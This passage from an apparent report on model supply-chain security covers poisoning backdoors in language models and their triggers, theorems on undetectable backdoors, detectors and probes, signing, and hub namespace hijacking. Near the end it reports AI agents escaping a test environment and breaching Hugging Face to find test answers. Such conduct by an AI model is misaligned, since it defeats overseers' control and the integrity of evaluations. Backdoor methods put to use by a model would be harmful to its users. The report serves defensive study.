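For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the words and word pieces that language models process), even 0.1 percent of the training data is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the kind used in the next experiment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

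The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training, so larger models were also trained on more clean text. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

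Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The trigger was "sudo", according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. In programming, "sudo" is a command that runs other commands with special privileges. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared in its input, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless effect because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors become visible only after fine-tuning.

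The researchers measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, yet they worked about equally well on both.

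Souly and colleagues also taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and their scores on standard language tests hardly changed, so a buyer who checked only those scores would have missed the backdoor.

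The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive safety training, and they regard earlier evidence on that question as inconclusive. When they continued training the English-to-German models on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened. They did not try to implant complex behavior, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in a particular situation. They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an outside attacker would need the developer to collect the documents and not filter them out. ExecutiveGov tells its defense readers that 250 documents posted online are enough to backdoor a model "of any size", which greatly overstates the result, because the largest model tested had 13 billion weights.

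Even so, the study matters to model buyers because an honest vendor that trains on web text could unknowingly deliver a backdoored model.

### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from those that users normally send, and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate on such prompts is *p*, the chance of 10,000 correct answers is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. If the model handles all of *n* prompts correctly, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is roughly 3/*n*.

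This result is useful for ordinary errors, but it provides almost no evidence about backdoors, because the attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. If a trigger is three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 32,000, the chance that it starts at any given position in random text is one in 32,000³, or about one in 33 trillion. If each of the 10,000 prompts has 100 positions where the trigger could start, the tester has about a one in 33 million chance of hitting it even once. Real prompts are not random tokens, but an attacker can choose a sequence that people never write. The model would then pass all the tester's prompts and still fail whenever the attacker used the trigger.

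More testing helps only if the trigger sometimes occurs in ordinary use. A tester needs about three million prompts for a 95 percent chance of including a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million. A date trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents* can go undetected through any number of prompts if they all give the current year. The tester also has to recognize the failure, which is easy with gibberish and much harder with a subtle flaw in code.

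Real backdoors often need a less exact trigger than this calculation assumes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave backdoored models randomly chosen pieces of their triggers. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers.

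A tester may therefore activate a backdoor by luck, but it would be unwise to rely on this. Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking triggers on their fine-tuned models, and these mostly failed to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train a model specifically not to respond to similar triggers.

### What the 2022 theorem proves

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether any method of inspection could do better than random testing. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

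Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so an inspector with unlimited computing time might still detect the backdoor. The result also depends on what the inspector can see, and they prove separate theorems for two cases.

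| | Inspector can only send inputs and read answers | Inspector has all the weights and the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden structure in random data, are hard |
| What the attacker tampers with | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
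| Can outsiders reuse the backdoor? | No, even after seeing examples | Yes, after seeing one example |

The construction for the first case uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, alongside the original classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. An ordinary loan application contains no valid signature, so the model returns the original classifier's answer. To use the backdoor, the attacker writes a valid signature into the least important digits of an application, and the checker overrides that answer. An inspector without the secret key cannot forge a signature, and so cannot find any input on which the altered model and the original differ.

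An inspector who has the weights might still notice that the model contains a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it. For the stronger case they use a simple type of classifier whose answer is the sign, plus or minus, of

Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)),

where *x* is the input. Honest training draws the numbers *gᵢ* at random and learns only the *wᵢ*. The attacker instead draws the *gᵢ* from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The whole sum changes sign, and the answer flips. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, so having the full model does not help the inspector.

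Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable, not that all are, so their conclusion that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad out of context. Their stronger theorem covers small networks whose first layer stays random, while developers of modern language models train every layer. They left open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial weights could survive such training. They also expected backdoors made by poisoning data to be detectable, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of them.

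If the theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can catch every backdoor in models from an untrusted trainer. Retraining may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network as a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot change.

One proposed way to prevent backdoors is for the client to supply the random numbers used in training and require cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and this works only if the client already knows how the model should be trained. Another proposal is to run the model on several noisy copies of each input and average the answers, which cancels the effect of small changes an attacker makes to the input. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's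 change, but too much noise makes the model less accurate.

### Backdoors taught through labels

An attacker who can only poison data has less power than the trainer in these proofs. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on the training examples. If the model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, the training program must have learned the rule from those examples, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. A defender who has the same number of labeled examples can run the same program and get an equally accurate copy of the rule.

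Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was 512 or more. After 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent. A harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Both sides' models scored about 50 percent on it, the same as guessing, although the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

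The proof helps only a defender who already has labeled examples of triggers, and an organization that has just received a model has none. Kaneko tried to find such examples with an existing search tool, on backdoors that activate only when several chosen strings appear together. The tool's examples worked as well as true ones for up to two strings. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten the method mostly failed. The search also used the attacker's chosen response, which a real defender would not know.

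The proof does not cover a supplier who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. Kaneko notes that researchers have built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A supplier with full control of training could do the same, so the reassuring result applies mainly to models that honest developers trained on poisoned data.

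### The TrojAI program

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI program in 2020 to find behavioral backdoors, which it calls Trojans. The program focused on finished models because an organization that gets a model from a vendor or a public collection usually cannot see the training data.

Research teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped test them on collections of clean and backdoored models. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text analysis, object detection, software for spotting malicious PDF files and, from April 2024, large language models.

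The teams developed two main approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the defender has a reference set of similar models. In larger models, the backdoor's traces are too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backward from the model's answers. For each label in the vehicle classifier, the detector would search for the smallest patch that makes the model give pictures that label. If a tiny patch makes the model label almost any picture "truck", and no other label has a patch that small, the model is suspect. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. Their executive summary ranks the approaches but doesn't give detection rates.

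Detectors raise alarms on some models that nobody has attacked. A classifier trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural Trojans and point out that an attacker can exploit them like planted ones. An alarm may therefore justify rejecting a model without being evidence of sabotage. The detectors also needed substantial rework for each new type of model, so success on image classifiers is weak evidence that a tool will work on text.

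Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They write that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models because the number of possible inputs is so large and new triggers, such as abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, are so subtle.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Microsoft published a way to avoid searching through every possible input. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed that backdoored language models memorize their poisoned training examples especially well and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps:

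1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for generating text.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the results.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
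4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response (88 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code, although in one case the trigger it recovered did not resemble the real one. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it found 83 percent of the backdoors, while two other tools, the earlier BAIT and ICLScan, found 77 percent and 42 percent.

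There were no false alarms in 13 models, but by the same calculation as before, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 percent. The researchers had also made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and all 45 used fixed phrases as triggers.

The scanner needs the complete model files, so it cannot check a model that a vendor offers only as an online service. It requires no retraining and no examples of the attack. Its last step depends partly on knowing the kind of harmful behavior to look for, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no such knowledge. They used one score to recognize fixed responses and another to recognize insecure code, and a different kind of behavior might need a new score.

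A vaguer trigger is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger combined a topic and a tone: obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step and used a somewhat different procedure, but the later steps cannot work unless the trigger appears in the model's output.

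### Watching for the trigger during use

A defender can also wait for the attacker to supply the trigger. A language model produces intermediate numbers called activations as it processes a prompt. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes detected when the backdoor in sleeper agent models became active, with an AUROC above 99 percent. This means that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger would score higher than a randomly chosen normal prompt more than 99 percent of the time. Some of the probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. However, a different family of models, or a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, might not produce the same signal.

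Researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, found similarly clear signals in models of 1 and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German at a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, and that switching some features off suppressed the unwanted language. But the researchers already knew the triggers. The features that best revealed a trigger were also not always the ones that controlled the response, so features that detect a trigger well do not necessarily show where to repair the model.

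A probe at the gateway cannot show that a model is free of backdoors, because nothing unusual happens inside the model until it receives the trigger. The probe has to run while the model is in use, and someone has to decide what happens when it raises an alarm.

| Method | Access it needs | Trigger it assumes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis in TrojAI | Weights, preferably with similar reference models | Any that leaves a statistical trace in the weights | Best on small models |
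| Trigger inversion in TrojAI | The model and a lot of computing time | One that a search can reconstruct | Arguably the most successful in the program |
| Microsoft's scanner | All model files | A fixed phrase that the model has memorized | 41 of 47 backdoors found, no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Linear probes | Activations while the model is in use | Any, but it has to appear in a prompt | AUROC above 99 percent on sleeper agent models |

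Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved scientific problem, because current methods can weaken a backdoor but cannot guarantee that none of it remains. When a scanner recovers a working trigger, replacing the model is therefore safer than trying to repair it. The replacement should not be another version retrained from the same original model, which may be the source of the backdoor.

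## What hashes, signatures and component lists prove about a model's origin

An organization that finds a backdoor in one model also needs to know which of its other models came from the same original. A file scanner cannot determine this, so staff need records of where each model came from. They also need to know which parts of those records they can check and which they have to take on trust.

### One changed weight in a three-file model

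SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. To make a different file with a given hash, an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, a number with 78 digits. Some older functions, such as MD5, are much weaker. An attacker can make two files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest supplier could submit one for inspection and deliver the other.

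Most models consist of several files, so a signer starts with a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. Suppose a supplier publishes a language model as three files, and an attacker who controls a download mirror changes one weight from 0.02 to 0.03. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

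| File | Hash in the supplier's manifest | Hash of the file received |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` (settings) | 4b1f | 4b1f |
| `tokenizer.json` (rules for splitting text into tokens) | 9e07 | 9e07 |
| `model.safetensors` (weights) | c52a | 18d3 |

Signing and checking take four steps:

1. The supplier computes the three hashes and writes them into the manifest.
2. The supplier signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else has.
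3. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. It is valid, because the attacker did not touch the manifest.
4. The recipient computes the hashes of the files that arrived and compares them with the manifest. The weights file does not match, so the recipient rejects the model.

The attacker could also change c52a to 18d3 in the manifest, but then the signature check would fail. If he signed a new manifest with his own key, the signature would be valid, and the recipient would detect the change only by checking whose key it was. He could also leave the three files alone and add a fourth, such as a Python script. All three hashes would still match, so the recipient's software has to reject any file that is not in the manifest.

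A successful signature check shows that someone with the private key signed the list of file hashes and that the files match it. It does not show that the signer trained the model or that the files are the current release. A mirror can offer an old version that has a known flaw and still has a valid signature.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing a model's weights or packaged program but not its templates and settings, which people often edit later. An attacker can then change how the model behaves through a template without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent this attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

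Harmless changes also break the match. If staff convert a pickle file to safetensors or round the weights to fewer bits, the maker's signature no longer covers the file they run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this problem in language models with rounded weights. The organization can sign the new file and record which original it came from. If the conversion software gives the same output every time, a second person can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Matching hashes are better evidence than the first person's word.

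### Signing with a key or with an account

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on open-source software security, publishes the specification for this kind of signature. The format, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), works with any type of model file. It keeps the signature in a separate file, and one signature can cover weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets together. A signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate from an organization's own certificate authority, or Sigstore.

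Sigstore removes the need to guard a private key for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the procedure. The publisher logs in to an account with an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for a short time. The publisher signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. A recipient checks the signature against an account name instead of a stored key. The example command for checking a model in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces version 1.0 of the signing tool, requires the expected account and its identity provider. The check is nearly useless if the recipient enters whatever account name came with the model.

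Sigstore's log records who signed a model but not which site distributed it. If the maker uploads the same signed file to two hubs, the signature is identical on both. This matters little to a recipient who only wants the maker's exact file, but the signature cannot confirm a vendor's claim to have used an approved source.

Recipients can check either kind of signature without an internet connection. With an ordinary key, they need the model, the signature file and the supplier's public key. They should get the key by a separate route, for example in person when they sign the contract, because an attacker who can replace the model in transit could also replace a key sent with it. They also need a way to learn if the supplier has withdrawn the key because it was stolen.

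Sigstore takes more preparation. The signature file includes the material needed to check it, such as a chain of certificates (*Sentry*, 2025). The signer's certificate expires soon after signing, so the recipient also needs evidence that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. A time-stamped log entry stored with the signature can provide this. Staff must copy the public keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and log onto the isolated machine, and update them when they change. The machine has no access to later log entries, so staff there would not find out if an intruder had been signing from the supplier's account.

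For models that are not public, ordinary keys are usually better because Sigstore's public log would reveal who signed something and when. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later version of the tool, also lists support for PKCS #11 hardware devices, which can hold a private key and sign with it without releasing it. A defense organization could check the supplier's signature at its network boundary, scan the files, and sign the approved copy with its own key. Machines inside the network would then need only one public key, but if the station holding the private key were compromised, every model would be affected.

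### Who signs models in practice

NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalog, in the OMS format, according to a July 2025 company post cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Users may not check those signatures, since *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking a download "remains manual". The same study describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. The add-on can check a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts, and Red Hat includes it in a commercial product. It acts only on programs that an administrator has labeled for checking, so if the administrator forgets the label, the model is not checked.

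HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing tool, claims that NGC and Google's Kaggle are "actively adopting" the standard, but this does not establish how many of Kaggle's models are signed. Uploaders to Hugging Face can sign their changes, but a recipient cannot count on a model's maker having signed the complete release.

### What a component list adds

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX is also an international standard, ECMA-424. Both began as formats for listing software components and now have fields for AI. CycloneDX can include a model card, which describes a model's design, training data and intended use. SPDX version 3 can record that a model was trained on a particular dataset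 or derived from another model.

Such a list mixes facts that the recipient can check with statements that only the supplier can confirm. For the vehicle classifier, it might look like this:

| Entry in the list | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights file | Compute it again and compare |
| Design: ResNet50 | Compare the names and dimensions of the tensors with those of a standard ResNet50 |
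| License: Apache 2.0 | Look up the terms of the original model and datasets, if the supplier named them correctly |
| Base model: a public ResNet50 | Test for similarity, which gives evidence but not certainty |
| Training data: 40,000 labeled photographs | Ask for the dataset and its hash, but matching them does not show that the supplier trained on it, or on nothing else |
| Trained by the supplier's own staff | Rely on the supplier or an auditor |

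A signature on a component list shows who made the statements in it and that nobody has changed them since. In a later dispute, the supplier can hardly deny having named a certain base model. But the signature doesn't prove that the statements are true. The supplier may have lied or made an honest mistake, for example if the developer of its base model hid where that model came from.

A record made automatically during training is stronger evidence of a model's origin than a form filled in afterward. SLSA, a framework for securing the way software is built, calls for a record of the build environment and the source repository. A training system could similarly log the hashes of the base model and the data it loads, then sign the record. The recipient would still have to trust whoever ran the system, but a supplier would have to tamper with the system to lie, rather than leave a line off a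 form.

Even unverified component lists are useful when researchers find a backdoor in a public model. An organization with a list for every system can search for that model's name in minutes. The search will miss systems whose suppliers left the name out, so finding nothing does not mean the organization is unaffected.

### Familiar names that lead to a stranger's model

Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by the author's account name followed by the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register an account name after its owner had deleted the account. If the new owner then recreated a model under its old name, every program that still used that name would download the new owner's version.

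Deleting an account normally stops these programs from working, which alerts their users. But if the owner first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working after the owner deletes the old account, and users get no warning. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model there, the redirect ends and users get the stranger's file.

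Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services. They found models in Google's Vertex AI catalog whose authors no longer existed on Hugging Face, registered one of the names, and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. Deploying the model through Vertex AI gave them access to the container it ran in, which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the endpoint, the service that runs the model. Vertex AI marked models with a green check, but this meant only that Google had verified they could be deployed, not who controlled the name.

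Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects and in Kaggle's catalog. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from deployment. When they published in September 2025, they considered the risk unresolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

They recommend asking for a specific commit, a saved state of the repository, instead of the latest version. A commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents, so a new owner cannot simply attach it to different files. For sensitive systems, they recommend keeping a scanned copy in the organization's own storage. A defense network cut off from the internet has to do this anyway, but the staff member who makes the first download can still get a new owner's files if the repository's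 name has been reused.

A lookalike publisher name can make an altered model appear to be the original. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this by editing the public language model GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that had made the original. The altered model, called PoisonGPT, answered most other questions normally and scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. If EleutherAI had signed its models, a check for its signature would have exposed the copy.

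Impostors can also fool the people who make a model. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who created an account that appeared to belong to a company. Employees found it, joined and uploaded private models. The researcher could read and change all of the models, and added remote-control software to one of them in a Keras Lambda layer. If the company had downloaded that model, the file would have come from an account its own staff used and trusted.

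Signatures tied to accounts do not fully solve this problem, because accounts can also change hands. If a supplier signs under an email address and the address's domain registration lapses, the next owner of the domain may be able to sign under the same address. The recipient therefore needs to review its list of accepted signers regularly.

### The 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems through software that processes datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), which quotes the hub's later technical timeline, reports that one route used the HDF5 data format to read local files and the other used a Jinja template to run code. Model files also use HDF5 and Jinja.

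No public report has found that the agents altered a model file. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, states that the company had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications, but does not explain how the company checked the models. It makes a stronger claim about the company's own container images and software packages, which the company had "verified clean". The later timeline goes further, stating that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests they were trying to pass, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

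These findings come from the company that was breached and depend on what its logs recorded. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached a few source-code repositories and obtained write permission, although Hugging Face found no unauthorized change that had shipped. The agents probably did not change any models, since both companies concluded that they were looking for test answers. An intruder who wanted to plant an altered model would have had more reason to hide the change.

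Hugging Face supplies both the model and the hash shown beside it. An intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too, or the hub's software may compute a new one automatically. If the recipient's file then matches the hash, that shows only that the download arrived intact. A signature has the same weakness if the hub holds the signing key.

A hash recorded elsewhere before the breach is independent evidence of whether a file has changed. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, and the company shut them out on July 13. If staff had downloaded a model on July 8 and recorded its hash offline, they could have downloaded the same version on July 14 and compared the hashes. A match would have shown that the two copies were the same, even if all the hub's logs were wrong. A hash on the maker's own website or a signature made with the maker's own key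 would also allow this check. A second hub's copy is less reliable evidence, because the hub may have copied the file from the first. Kaggle, for example, offers thousands of models that originated on Hugging Face.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

A vendor may not disclose its base model, or may claim to have trained its model from scratch. The buyer still has reason to check, because a backdoor can survive retraining and some rules exclude models from particular countries. An ancestry test compares the vendor's model with a suspected base model and looks for similarities that would be unlikely if different developers had trained the two separately.

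Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test that needs only the models' answers. It gives both models the same short, random prompts and compares the next token that each considers most likely. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which they agree:

μ = (number of matching tokens) / (number of prompts)

No fixed value of μ shows descent, because unrelated models also agree on many tokens. The test therefore measures how often the suspect model agrees with control models, comparable models known not to be its ancestors. A candidate counts as the parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with every control.

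Suppose a vendor's model agrees with a suspected parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 430. If the true rates of agreement were equal, a lead that large would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000. If the model agreed with the suspected parent on only 440 prompts, the smaller lead would occur by chance about a third of the time, and the test would not identify a parent. The full test adjusts for the number of controls, so that sampling error causes a false identification in at most 5 percent of cases.

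Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. In the table, precision is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of true parent-child pairs that the test found.

| Prompts per model | Models of 1 to 4 billion weights: precision | Recall | Models under 1 billion weights: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
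| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

More prompts increased recall but slightly reduced precision. With enough prompts, even a small difference in similarity becomes statistically significant. A significance test can rule out chance as the cause of that difference, but it can't rule out that the models are slightly more alike because they learned from similar data.

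The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 percent for the larger models and below 10 percent for the smaller ones, which included specialized medical and coding models. Even unrelated coding models will agree more often with each other than with a general-purpose model. A buyer testing a specialized military model may struggle to find suitable controls.

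A buyer whose vendors rarely conceal a base model would also probably see lower precision than these figures. At least 383 of the 531 smaller models in the experiment were derived from another model, and where true cases are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the positive results. The test does better when the buyer already suspects a particular parent. Precision was then close to 100 percent, and recall was about the same.

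All these results are for vendors who do not try to defeat the test. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately alter a model's answers to reduce the similarity, but did not test this. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that uses ordinary text replies and allows for differences in how vendors set up their services, but it also assumes that nobody is evading it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) calls earlier tests of output similarity "not always reliable". A positive result is a good reason to demand an explanation from the vendor, but a negative result should not clear a vendor who has a motive to hide the base model.

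The developer of a base model can build in a watermark, a deliberate pattern that identifies models later derived from that model. The developer must add the watermark before release, and retraining often destroys it.

A buyer who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. Light retraining usually leaves most weights close to their original values, whereas the weights of two models trained separately from different random numbers don't match in this way. However, rearranging a direct copy's neurons by Wood and Stringer's method would make it look unrelated in a position-by-position comparison, while hardly changing its answers. The buyer would then have to match up the neurons first, or compare the models' answers instead.

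## What contracts and program records show about defense use

In the clearest public record of a defense purchase, the US Air Force hired HiddenLayer in 2023 to install its model scanner. Most of the other records concern research, component lists or permission to compete for work. Many come from vendors, so while they are good evidence that a contract exists, they don't provide strong evidence that the product worked.

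### The Air Force contracts

In October 2023, HiddenLayer (2023) announced a $1.25 million contract from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm. A federal research program for small businesses funded the contract, which skipped the program's exploratory first phase. Daigle (2023), in *AI contract with U.S. Air Force will secure smart systems*, reported that HiddenLayer would install three products: its Model Scanner, a reporting tool for security audits, and MLDR, which monitors models in use for signs of attack. File scanning was only part of the job, and neither account says how much of the money was for it. Both accounts date from the week of the announcement and describe planned work.

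In April 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) announced a second contract, worth $1.8 million, from AFWERX for "AI Detection & Response", which also monitors models in use. The University at Buffalo (2024) named four faculty members who would work on the project, so the award has some outside confirmation. It does not show that the Air Force bought more file scanning.

In June 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced that its platform was "Awardable" in the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, which the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs. The marketplace holds pitch videos that officials have already scored in a competition. A listing should make a purchase quicker, but it doesn't require any government customer to buy the product.

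### A place on SHIELD

On December 23, 2025, HiddenLayer (2025) announced that the Missile Defense Agency had selected it for SHIELD, a ten-year contract for work on Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system. The $151 billion in the announcement's headline is a ceiling shared by all the companies on the contract, according to Forecast International's *Pentagon Mobilizes Industrial Base for “Golden Dome” Missile Shield* (2026).

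The Missile Defense Agency's *List of Scalable Homeland Innovative Enterprise Layered Defense (SHIELD) Contract Holders* (2026) had 2,440 entries by January 15, 2026. The agency had selected 1,014 companies on December 2, 2025, and another 1,086 on December 18. HiddenLayer is number 999 on the list, which is alphabetical and also includes universities, a machine shop and a construction consultancy.

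HiddenLayer attributes its selection to successful past work for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. But the Missile Defense Agency received only 2,463 proposals, according to Washington Technology's *MDA awards 1,014 companies slots on $151B Golden Dome contract vehicle* (2025), so nearly every bidder seems to have got a place. The comparison is rough because some companies have several entries (Honeywell has three).

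A place on SHIELD allows a company to compete for task orders, the individual jobs the government pays for. MeriTalk reported that the agency committed no money when it made the first awards. A later official notice, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *MDA awards second in a series of awards for $151B SHIELD IDIQ*, told holders that the agency had begun preparing orders and would contact them about opportunities. Neither HiddenLayer's announcement nor the agency's list mentions an order for model scanning. An order with a description and a price would be much better evidence of use than a place on SHIELD.

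### Protect AI and Manifest

In April 2025, Protect AI announced a partnership with Leidos, a large government contractor. According to ExecutiveBiz (2025), Leidos was to use Protect AI's platform, including the Guardian model scanner, in Leidos technology projects for federal agencies. The agreement was between two suppliers, so it shows how Guardian might reach a defense network but not that a defense customer had ordered it.

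Manifest, a company that sells software for managing component lists, has had more direct defense work. Its *Pioneering artificial intelligence security for defense applications* announced an AFWERX contract on AI bills of materials, with Tufts University as its partner. In February 2024, Manifest (2024) reported a further $1,799,547 from AFWERX to extend its ordinary software component lists to more Air Force users. That September, Manifest (2024) announced pilots in four parts of the Defense Department, also for software component lists. The reseller Carahsoft now advertises a Manifest product that tracks where AI models came from and can run on disconnected networks. None of this work involves scanning model files for malicious code.

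### The Army's AI bill of materials

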